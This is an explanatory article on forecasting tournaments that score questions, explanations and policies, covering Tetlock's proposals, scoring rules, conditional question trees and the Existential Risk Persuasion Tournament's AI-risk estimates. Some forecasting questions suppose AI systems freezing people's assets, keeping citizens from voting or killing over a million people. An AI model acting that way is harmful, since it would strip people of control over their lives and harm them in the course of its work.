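# Full-inference-cycle tournaments: forecasting contests that reward questions, explanations and policies

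## What accuracy-only tournaments leave out, and what Tetlock proposed

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events and the organisers score those probabilities once they know the outcomes. Full-inference-cycle tournaments, a proposed extension, would also score the questions participants devise, the explanations they write and their judgments about which policies would reduce a danger. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for such contests since the mid-2010s. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, where they call the contests "second-generation" tournaments and apply them to threats to humanity's survival.

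### Keeping score

A tournament question needs a deadline and an answer that nobody can dispute afterwards. A typical one, from AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Forecasters state a probability, revise it as news comes in, and receive a score that accumulates over time and across questions.

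The formula behind the score has to discourage posturing. During the seminar that Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gave to a group of scientists and technologists, the political scientist Robert Axelrod described the temptation: an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, but one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because under it a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability she believes. Two such rules matter here. Write f for the probability that the forecaster gave to whichever outcome occurred. Then, in the versions that Karger and colleagues use:

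Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

Someone who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

Suppose the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q. Her expected Brier score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest only when q equals p, so the rule is proper. Any other report adds 2(p − q)² to that expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, the added penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q equals p. The added Brier penalty depends only on the gap between p and q, while the logarithmic one also depends on their ratio.

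The choice between the Brier and logarithmic rules hardly matters for everyday probabilities. If the true chance is 50% and the forecast is 50.9%, the penalty under both rules is about 0.000162. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the error is still 0.9 points and the Brier penalty is the same, although the forecaster has understated the danger tenfold. The logarithmic penalty is about 0.014, some 87 times as large. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for rare events because of this sensitivity. Under that rule, a forecaster who declares something impossible and then sees it happen also scores minus infinity, which later forecasts cannot make up for as they could under the Brier rule.

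The advantage is an average over many questions, though. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the 1% event doesn't occur, and the forecaster who said 0.1% finishes 0.009 ahead of the one who said 1%. When it does occur, she finishes 2.3 behind. An organiser would want hundreds of comparable questions before trusting the difference, and there will never be that many about human extinction.

Some scholars would go further and penalise underestimates of catastrophe more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues reject this. They want forecasters to report what they believe, and policymakers to decide afterwards how much caution the stakes justify.

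### What the IARPA tournaments showed

In 2005, Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. The study had no public winners or losers because he had to promise the experts anonymity. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then ran a competition from 2011 to 2015 with five research teams and a control group.

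The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. IARPA had hoped a team might beat the unweighted average of the crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The project beat it by more than 50% in the first year. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

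The project assigned its forecasters at random to different working conditions, which gave some evidence about what caused their forecasts to improve. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit about 10% of the improvement to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training against common biases and 10% to having people work in teams or trade in prediction markets. The training took about an hour. Better statistical methods contributed more, a further 35% over plain averaging. The main method was to push the averaged probability towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that people who lean the same way on different information together know more than any one of them.

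Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of their own. In the second year, their averaged forecasts beat the goals IARPA had set for the fourth. Their accuracy did not regress towards the mean, although several experts the project consulted had expected it to. They were better calibrated than other participants, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. They were better still at discrimination, which is giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. Discrimination matters because someone who only ever says 40% or 60% can be perfectly calibrated and still tell you almost nothing. By one measure, the superforecasters' forecasts 400 days ahead were about as good as ordinary participants' forecasts 80 days ahead.

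How much of this is talent remains unclear. The superforecasters were given a flattering title and worked with one another, and Tetlock and colleagues admitted in 2014 that they did not know how well the same people would have done without the label, or how well others would have done with it. The results do show that people can put probabilities on one-off political events, contrary to an old complaint. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock proposes collecting hundreds of events that smart people call unique and checking the forecasts as a set. The best forecasters were fairly well calibrated across such a set.

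### What the scores leave out

The IARPA questions mostly concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, and the organisers picked events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. These choices allowed quick feedback and scores that separated good forecasters from bad, but they also mean that the tournaments provide almost no evidence about forecasting distant or very unlikely events. In Tetlock's earlier work, hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance on questions about events five years away.

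Tetlock also described a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing questions. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable or what China intends, but tournament questions can only cover specifics such as Spanish bond yields or a naval clash at a named shoal. He conceded that this resembled the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is good there. Intelligence officials wrote the IARPA questions at first, and a group of political scientists at the Good Judgment Project took over in the third year. Participants earned nothing for thinking of better questions.

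The tournaments also gave no credit for explaining a forecast. A person can be right for bad reasons, or wrong despite understanding the forces at work, and an accuracy score does not reveal either. Tetlock suspected that forecasting and explaining are less closely related skills than people suppose. A superforecaster who wants to know whether an African head of state will survive the year may look up how long such leaders usually last and adjust a little for unrest. This method is sound but a bit dull, and decision-makers tend to want a story they can act on.

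The last thing accuracy-only tournaments leave out is how to get from a forecast to a decision. A minister who knows that a pandemic has a 3% chance of starting next year still doesn't know whether to buy vaccines or regulate laboratories. The project could not pay people for accuracy and gave everyone the same modest sum, so the reward for accuracy was mostly reputation. But reputation was a strong motive, and forecasters could earn it only by being accurate.

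### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks the trouble goes deeper. In a 2022 paper on single-point forecasts, he and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" where extreme losses are concerned. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the argument in its clearest form. Let K be some threshold of harm, say a million deaths, and let P(K) be the chance of exceeding it, which is what a tournament asks for. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

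G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is the probability multiplied by the harm at the threshold. The integral adds all the harm past that point, which a yes-or-no forecast doesn't measure. For losses whose probability falls off as a power of their size, x to the power −α, the integral equals the first term divided by (α − 1). The two terms are equal when α is 2, the integral is ten times the first term when α is 1.1, and it is infinite when α is 1 or below. Taleb and colleagues put α for wars and pandemics well below 1. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true figure is finite, but most of the expected harm would still come from a few enormous events, which a yes-or-no question does not distinguish from far less harmful ones past the threshold.

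Tetlock and colleagues replied that their programme was never meant to measure such tails; IARPA wanted better answers to short-run geopolitical questions and got them. Tetlock's group also argued that the two programmes complement each other. An alarm system has to trade missed disasters against false alarms, and better forecasters can catch the same share of disasters with fewer false alarms. On the group's illustrative curves, when superforecasters catch half of all real events, their false-alarm rate is 16%, against 31% for ordinary forecasters. How sensitive to make the alarm is a separate question of values, and Taleb may well be right to want it sensitive. But society cannot prepare for every imaginable catastrophe. Taleb himself allows that some risk claims are frivolous, and separating those from the serious ones requires at least an implicit judgment of probability.

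In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues deny that the programmes fit together at all. They point out that when a distribution becomes more skewed, fewer events may cross the threshold while those that do become worse, so P(K) falls as G(K) rises. Skill at predicting one then doesn't help with predicting the other. They also ask why the forecasters are not rich if they are so good, and they ask for proof that moving an estimate of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% has ever helped anyone make a decision.

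Taleb's side is right about the mathematics, and anyone who reads a single threshold forecast as a measure of expected harm is making the mistake they describe. An organiser can avoid it by asking for the whole distribution, and Karger and colleagues propose a tool with which forecasters mark the death tolls they consider 50%, 1% or 0.1% likely. The problem largely disappears for outright extinction, because no greater loss of life lies beyond that threshold. Whether anybody can estimate such small probabilities remains in doubt. Tetlock's side partly conceded this. They expected the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

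### From a 2014 article to a research programme

The proposal took shape over about eight years. In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues were already writing about a "next generation" of tournaments, but these were meant to settle scientific and policy disputes. Rival camps would agree beforehand on which results should change their minds, then stake their reputations on predictions.

By the Edge classes of August and September 2015, the emphasis had moved to the questions. Tetlock proposed clusters of small, checkable indicators that together bear on a large issue. For whether China is growing more aggressive, the indicators might include fishing rights, drone sales and defense spending. He also mentioned MIT professor Drazen Prelec's idea of asking forecasters what a panel of experts will conclude about Russia's aggressiveness a year from now, since the panel's verdict can be checked even though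 "aggressiveness" has no agreed measure. In the following class, Tetlock used the name "second generation forecasting tournaments" and estimated that the field was at least two-thirds short of a method that could guide policy.

The 2022 report turned these ideas into a design. Members of Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who commit money to charity, paid for the work. A trial, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), followed within months. Superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity in the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the institute, which has since become the main center for this research.

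### Four stages and a guess at their value

Karger and colleagues divide the work into forecasts, questions, explanations and policies. At each stage, there is no timely answer to check the work against. Nobody can look up whether a question was worth asking, or what a policy would have done if a government had adopted it.

Their main way around this is reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides accurate forecasters into separate teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If forecasters on both teams expect the other team to make an honest effort, their best strategy should be to work out the true answer. The organiser can then score the forecasts in days instead of decades.

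At the forecasting stage, participants predict both the event and the other team's forecast of it. At the question stage, teams build conditional trees, in which early events change the probability of a later catastrophe, and compete to find the most informative branches. An explanation earns credit when it makes its readers more accurate, so a persuasive but misleading argument counts against its author. At the policy stage, teams estimate how likely a harm is with and without a given measure, and predict each other's estimates.

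The authors also guess at what all this might be worth. Suppose unbiased forecasters see a 10% chance that a biological catastrophe wipes out humanity by 2100, and a policymaker asks one trusted expert to pick a countermeasure, which brings the risk down to 8%. That is a reduction of 2 points. Having expert teams judge the policies raises it by a factor of 1.2, to 2.4 points. Better explanations multiply that by 1.25, better questions by 1.1 and better forecasts by 1.3:

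0.02 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.3 ≈ 0.043

The risk falls by about 4.3 points, to 5.7%, which is 2.3 points lower than with ordinary advice. That 2.3-point difference amounts to 23 million expected lives saved for every billion at stake.

They call the factors "guesswork", and none of the four comes from an experiment. They also note that, because the factors are multiplied, a stage that goes badly shrinks the total. If teams built bad trees and the questions made advice 30% worse, the total reduction in risk would be 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 if the organiser had skipped that stage. A larger assumption is that better forecasts lead to lower risk. Every factor measures a fall in risk, but tournaments have so far measured gains in accuracy, which lower a risk only if somebody with power chooses differently because of them. How often that would happen depends on which options are politically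 feasible and how much a change in probability would sway the decision-makers. Karger and colleagues call it "the ultimate elusive metric".

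## Writing and choosing the questions

An organiser who wants to know about human extinction cannot simply ask about it and wait. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters to spend much of their time on nearer events that may be precursors of a distant catastrophe. They justify this with a simple model:

usefulness = accuracy × rapidity of delivery

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy is the improvement over the score of someone who knows nothing about the subject. Rapidity of delivery is in effect warning time. A perfect forecast that a solar storm will kill everyone tomorrow would come too late to be useful. The authors assume that the first few years of warning help most.

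Accuracy falls as the event gets further away. If a forecaster's short-term accuracy is a, her accuracy on an event t years ahead is a × d^√t, where d is below 1. If d is 0.75, she keeps 56% of her short-term accuracy at four years and 24% at 25 years. If d is 0.9, she keeps 59% at 25 years. Usefulness peaks at 5 to 10 years for d = 0.75 and at 20 to 40 years for d = 0.9. The authors hope that the quick feedback from reciprocal scoring will raise d.

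These curves are hypothetical, and neither value of d comes from data. They are also fairly flat. Under the paper's formulas, when d is 0.75, a two-year forecast has more than four-fifths of the peak usefulness and a 50-year forecast has about half. Karger and colleagues conclude that policymakers should rely on questions that resolve in one to three years, supplemented by reciprocally scored forecasts for years four to ten. They cite modelling by Millner and Heyen in which short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones as long as policymakers can change course when new data arrive. That condition would be hard to meet for a catastrophe that might come with little warning.

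The model also leaves out relevance, as its authors acknowledge. Someone still has to find near events that bear on the distant one.

### Clusters of early signs

Tetlock's earlier answer, proposed in 2015, was to use clusters of small indicators. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation with Nathan Labenz at an effective altruism conference, he called the method "Bayesian question clustering". One of his two examples was a scenario in which AI would cause upheaval in white-collar labour markets by 2040 or 2050. Experts had nominated signs that included a computer beating the world Go champion in 2016, driverless Ubers carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas in 2018 and the automation of half of American accounting jobs by 2020. The Go victory happened, which Tetlock thought made the scenario slightly more likely. From the whole cluster, he concluded in 2019 that the future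 was coming, but more slowly than some people had thought in 2015.

For another scenario, widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, the experts also supplied likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a sign if the scenario is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if not. They gave a ratio of 2.5 to Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot completing an Army navigation course untethered by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020.

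Suppose a forecaster initially gives the scenario a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the robot succeeds, she multiplies the odds by 2.5, which raises the chance to 38%. If the aircraft also wins, she doubles the odds, which raises it to 56%. This second step assumes that the two signs are separate pieces of evidence. If a general advance in machine vision caused both results, she has counted it twice. The organisers therefore asked experts for signs that were strongly correlated with the outcome but only weakly with one another.

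She also can't work out how much to change her estimate if the robot fails from the likelihood ratio for success alone. If success has a 50% chance when the world is on the way to robotic warfare and a 20% chance otherwise, failure should lower her probability of robotic warfare from 20% to about 14%. If the chances are 5% and 2%, the ratio is still 2.5, but failure should barely change her estimate.

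Tetlock did not vouch for the ratios, whose quality depended on the judgement of the experts who chose them. Karger and colleagues raise the same problem about the choice of signs, since an organiser who relies on experts' hunches has no objective way to check whether the experts chose well.

### Building a conditional tree

The proposed remedy is to have teams map how the events connect in a tree of questions, then compete on the trees. A team starts from a final outcome, such as nuclear war, and works back to events that would change its probability. It arranges these events by date, and the earliest should resolve within a few years. Each event splits the tree into a branch where it happens and a branch where it does not, and the later questions appear on both. The team wants to cover the main routes to disaster without exhausting the forecasters, so it has to drop most of the events it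 thinks of.

A panel of superforecasters then estimates the probability of every event on every branch. If two teams have built similar trees, they talk until they agree on one. If the trees are very different, the organiser can collect forecasts on both and keep the better one. Karger and colleagues regard this as the hardest task in the tournament and would have teams practise on games such as Battleship, where their questions can be compared with an ideal sequence worked out by a computer.

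The organiser compares trees by their Evidence Ratio. Let A be the first event and X a later one. Then

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average SD)

The means are taken across forecasters. SD is the standard deviation of their answers within a branch, averaged over the two branches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when the answer to the first question would shift the average forecast a lot and forecasters agree closely within each branch.

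The paper illustrates this with two trees about AI. The first begins with whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The chance that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The second begins with whether the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way. Both trees end with the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

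The example gives no standard deviations, so suppose that forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of 12 points on one branch of the programming tree and 8 on the other, and ignore ε. The Evidence Ratio for the growth question is then

(0.45 − 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = 3.5

It is zero for the baseball tree, whatever the standard deviations, because the gap between the branches is zero. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The first tree implies a 27.5% chance of explosive growth overall, and the second implies 15%.

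### Where the Evidence Ratio goes wrong

The formula has no term for how likely the first event is. For example, an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance might raise the average forecast of X from 10% to 90% if it happened. With the same 10-point spread among forecasters, its Evidence Ratio is 8, more than twice that of the programming benchmark. But the event will almost certainly not happen, and forecasters would learn almost nothing from its absence. On average, learning whether it happened would move their forecasts by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 17.5 points for the benchmark, which has an even chance of being passed.

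Karger and colleagues warn about this in a footnote. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its chance below 1 in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely but would barely change those estimates. They tell teams to look for questions between these extremes, though a team that wants the highest ratio has a reason to ignore that advice.

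Agreement also raises the ratio whether or not the forecasters are right. A panel that shares a mistaken theory will give similar answers. If the forecasters in the programming example copied one another until their spread fell from 10 points to 2, the ratio would rise from 3.5 to 17.5 with no new evidence about AI. An event gets a low ratio if only a few forecasters consider it momentous, even if those few are correct.

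### The 2024 test on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000.

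The institute's staff turned these ideas into 75 questions. For example, one interviewee imagined AI depriving large numbers of people of control over their own lives, with an inadequate public response. The finished question leaves out the public response and lists five ways people could lose control by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or keeping 5% of eligible citizens from voting in a national election.

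To compare questions, the researchers did not use the Evidence Ratio. They measured the value of information, which does take account of how likely an event is. Let c be the event in question and D the penalty under the logarithmic rule that a forecaster would expect if she kept her old probability of extinction after learning the answer. Then

value of information = P(c) × D(if c happens) + (1 − P(c)) × D(if it does not)

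Dividing a question's value of information by the value of learning outright whether extinction will occur gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the question should remove. For instance, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the lockout scenario at 0.5%, but thought the scenario would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. The question's value of information is about 0.0020 out of a possible 0.0079, so it should remove 25% of this person's uncertainty.

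Eight superforecasters screened the 75 questions at about a minute each. They later spent around 20 minutes apiece on the survivors and on popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The final comparison pitted 13 questions from the interviews against 10 from the platforms. Some of the results were:

| Question | Origin | Average share of uncertainty removed |
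|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI locks many people out of assets, voting, travel or the internet (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (by mid-2027) | Platforms | 0.28% |
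| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor (before 2030) | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

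A few people account for much of this. Most of the lockout question's 3.55% average comes from the superforecaster in the example above, and without that answer the average would be about 0.5%. The interview questions would still be several times as informative as the platform ones, but no difference between two individual questions in the main survey was significant. The superforecasters' ratings were also unstable. For the questions up to 2030, the correlation between their one-minute judgments and their longer ones two months later was 0.03. All of them had rated the revenue question worthless in the one-minute round.

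The interview questions also faced fairly weak competition. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, platform users pick questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers would change their minds about extinction. Most of the interview questions, by contrast, had passed a screening for informativeness. Two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the lower half of the rankings scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the leading platform questions. So the test gives decent evidence that people who look for informative questions find better ones than people who don't. It is much less certain that the tree itself helps, because nobody asked a similar group of experts for a plain list of questions.

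Few of the forecasters found conditional probabilities easy. Their answers often implied that the early event and extinction together were more likely than extinction itself, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise. A full tree is harder still, and seven superforecasters who worked through four of the best questions had to consider 16 combinations of answers. They would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 10.7 if all four went badly, and cut it to about a third of its original value if none did.

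All 13 interview questions in the comparison have deadlines in 2030 or later, and only one of the full set of 75 has a 2026 date. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the participants as questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would. That would test only whether people can predict their own reactions, not whether those reactions are correct. Like the Evidence Ratio, the value of information cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

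### Who should write them

Karger and colleagues expect superforecasters to make better predictions than specialists, but specialists to build better trees. They also expect specialists to raise more false alarms about events that fit their theories, and to be slower to notice when events diverge from those theories. Tetlock said in 2019 that subject-matter experts are good at generating questions, but that he was not so sure about their answers.

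The 2024 test's results are consistent with this division of labour, but three superforecasters are too few to compare with 21 specialists. The test did show that specialists raise ideas that the platforms neglect. A researcher judged that existing questions fully or mostly captured only two of the 31 ideas about AI alignment from the interviews. Many interviewees said the exercise made them think in new ways, but they were much less keen to come back and rate the questions.

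The best question also depends on who will use the answer. A separate group of 11 specialists, who on average put the risk of extinction at 17%, rated some of the same questions. Learning whether an aligned, human-level AI would exist by 2070 would remove nearly 15% of their uncertainty. It would remove 0.37% of the uncertainty of the superforecasters, who on average put the risk at 0.25%. Since nearly all the specialists were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, the researchers could not tell whether expertise or prior opinion explained the difference. An organiser who wants to inform both groups probably needs questions from both lists.

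### Questions too dangerous to ask

A good question directs people's attention to what matters, and some of those people may want to cause a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues say it would be reckless to hold a contest on which pathogens someone could most efficiently edit to do the greatest harm. They add that an intelligence agency could perhaps run one in secret if the benefit of better countermeasures outweighed the risk of a leak.

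They take a position between people who resist any limit on inquiry and people who would veto research whenever an expert can describe a plausible misuse. The two sides disagree partly about facts. One may put the chance that destructive technology outpaces defences at 1 in 1,000, and the other at 999 in 1,000. The authors would ask each side to predict how the other expects an impartial panel of scientists to judge this, hoping that their probabilities converge and only the disagreement about values remains. In the meantime, they would slow down when leading scientists raise the alarm, as those scientists have about engineered pandemics, and otherwise proceed at full speed.

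This gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to approve a particular question. Careful wording can reduce some of the risk. One question in the 2024 test asks whether a panel of experts will agree by 2030 that a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction is possible, and that someone could probably make one for under $5 million within 70 years. A yes would alert governments without naming an organism or a technique, although it might also encourage a terrorist group to try.

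### How much AI can do

The 2024 method required more than 20 interviews, 75 draft questions and hours of rating. McCaslin and colleagues suggested using language models for some of this work, and models can now draft questions well. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in under a week in autumn 2025. AI agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted about 14,000 questions. Other agents checked how ambiguous and difficult each draft was and whether a machine could find the answer, then rejected nearly nine in ten.

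In January 2026, another set of agents looked up the outcomes. A human expert checked 100 of them and found four errors. The expert also judged that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer. The researchers estimate that about 4% of all the questions have this problem, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so using agents saves considerable time. Outside forecasters who reviewed a sample of the questions accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as flawed.

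All of these questions resolved within about three months, and the agents selected them for clarity and difficulty. Nobody measured what they would reveal about a distant risk. The system therefore does much of the work of the institute's question writers, but not that of the specialists who decided what was worth asking. There is slight evidence that models could help with that too. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI forecaster break questions into smaller ones before answering, its average Brier score improved by about 6%. An organiser could have models propose thousands of candidate precursors and rank them by value of information. But the ranking would still depend on somebody's conditional forecasts, which were the least reliable part of the 2024 test.

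## Rewarding explanations that improve other people's forecasts

Even a well-chosen forecasting question produces only a number. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed a "hybrid" tournament to get explanations that are helpful as well as convincing. Each team would offer explanations to the other and earn credit only if the other team's forecasts moved towards what happened.

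A team that exaggerated climate dangers to build support for a carbon tax would score lower when its readers' forecasts turned out worse. Readers would also lose accuracy if they accepted a bad argument, or miss a chance to improve if they dismissed a good one.

### The persuasiveness formula

Let p be a reader's forecast before seeing the explanation and Δ the change afterwards. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

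persuasiveness = average over readers of [(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²]

This is the average fall in squared error, which is half the Brier score as defined earlier. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 60%. If the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.16, a gain of 0.33. If it does not, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.36, a loss of 0.27.

If the true chance is q, the expected gain is Δ × (2q − 2p − Δ), which is largest when the reader's new forecast equals q. An author who believes the chance is 60% therefore does best, on average, by bringing readers to exactly 60%. In the example, the explanation helps on average if the true chance is above 45%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

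A single outcome is weak evidence of an explanation's value. If the true chance is 60%, the explanation was exactly right, but it will still worsen the reader's score by 0.27 four times in ten, and its average gain is only 0.09. An organiser would need about 43 independent questions, each with a shift as large as this one, before that average was two standard errors above zero. Extra readers are no substitute for extra questions, because everyone who forecasts the same event shares its outcome.

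Explanations about rare events are harder still to reward, because raising readers' forecasts from 0.1% to 1% barely changes their expected squared error, even when 1% is right. Karger and colleagues let the organiser use logarithmic scores instead.

An author also earns no credit under the formula for rightly persuading readers not to change a forecast. If two authors make the same good point, the one whose version readers see first gets the credit, so an organiser would have to vary the order.

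Nobody will know the outcome of a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organiser can score explanations only on questions that resolve soon, and has to hope that people who explain near events well also explain distant ones well. Karger and colleagues also propose running some contests after the events, in which teams explain their own and each other's successes and failures.

### How the XPT worked

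The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first trial of the idea. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers meant to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, in practice, teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The 2022 report had warned that the explanations people find most persuasive might be the least helpful. A vote can't detect that, because it measures what readers think helped them.

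Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, nine in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general. In the first of four stages, participants made their forecasts alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

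Participants all estimated the risks of extinction and catastrophe by several dates up to 2100, and each also answered a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. For the distant ones, they asked participants for their own beliefs without paying for accuracy, then offered rewards for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. The published estimates are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which earned no reward.

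### What the two groups believed in 2022

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. These were the median estimates at the end of the tournament. The figures for a particular danger come from experts in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
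| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for one caused by AI. But they thought AI much more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Superforecasters and experts agreed about natural causes, which suggests that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. Forecasters can estimate a rate for asteroids and volcanoes from a long record that doesn't exist for AI.

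The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw only a 2% to 3% chance.

A survey of the public casts some doubt on all the low estimates. Several hundred people gave medians of 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, which fall between the experts' and the superforecasters' answers. After the researchers showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, the medians dropped to one in 30 million and one in 15 million. When the researchers later removed the least likely events from the list, several people picked the lowest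 number that remained, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely". As of September 2024, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who may be less susceptible, so nobody knew how much their estimates depended on how the organisers asked.

### Four months of argument

In their first, private forecasts, AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, the experts had fallen to 3%, and the superforecasters had moved slightly away from them, to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

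Karger called persuasion "largely a wash", and the news at the time may partly explain even the experts' shift. The shift is also harder to interpret because about half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' median could therefore have changed partly because different people were answering. Karger suspects that those who left would not have changed their minds much, but agrees that their departure was a serious problem for measuring persuasion.

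Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal Bayesian reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views and feel freer to do so when an embarrassing score is far in the future. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. These people also overestimated how much long-run risk others saw.

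The first of these findings has an innocent explanation. Someone may sincerely believe that AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable, and so give moderate forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second finding fits the authors' account better, although people with all sorts of opinions tend to overestimate how many others share them.

Several participants blamed the format. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months, their enthusiasm was fading, and posting in the discussions was optional. One participant suspected that working in separate teams during the earlier stage had made each side more stubborn. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects adequately in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls.

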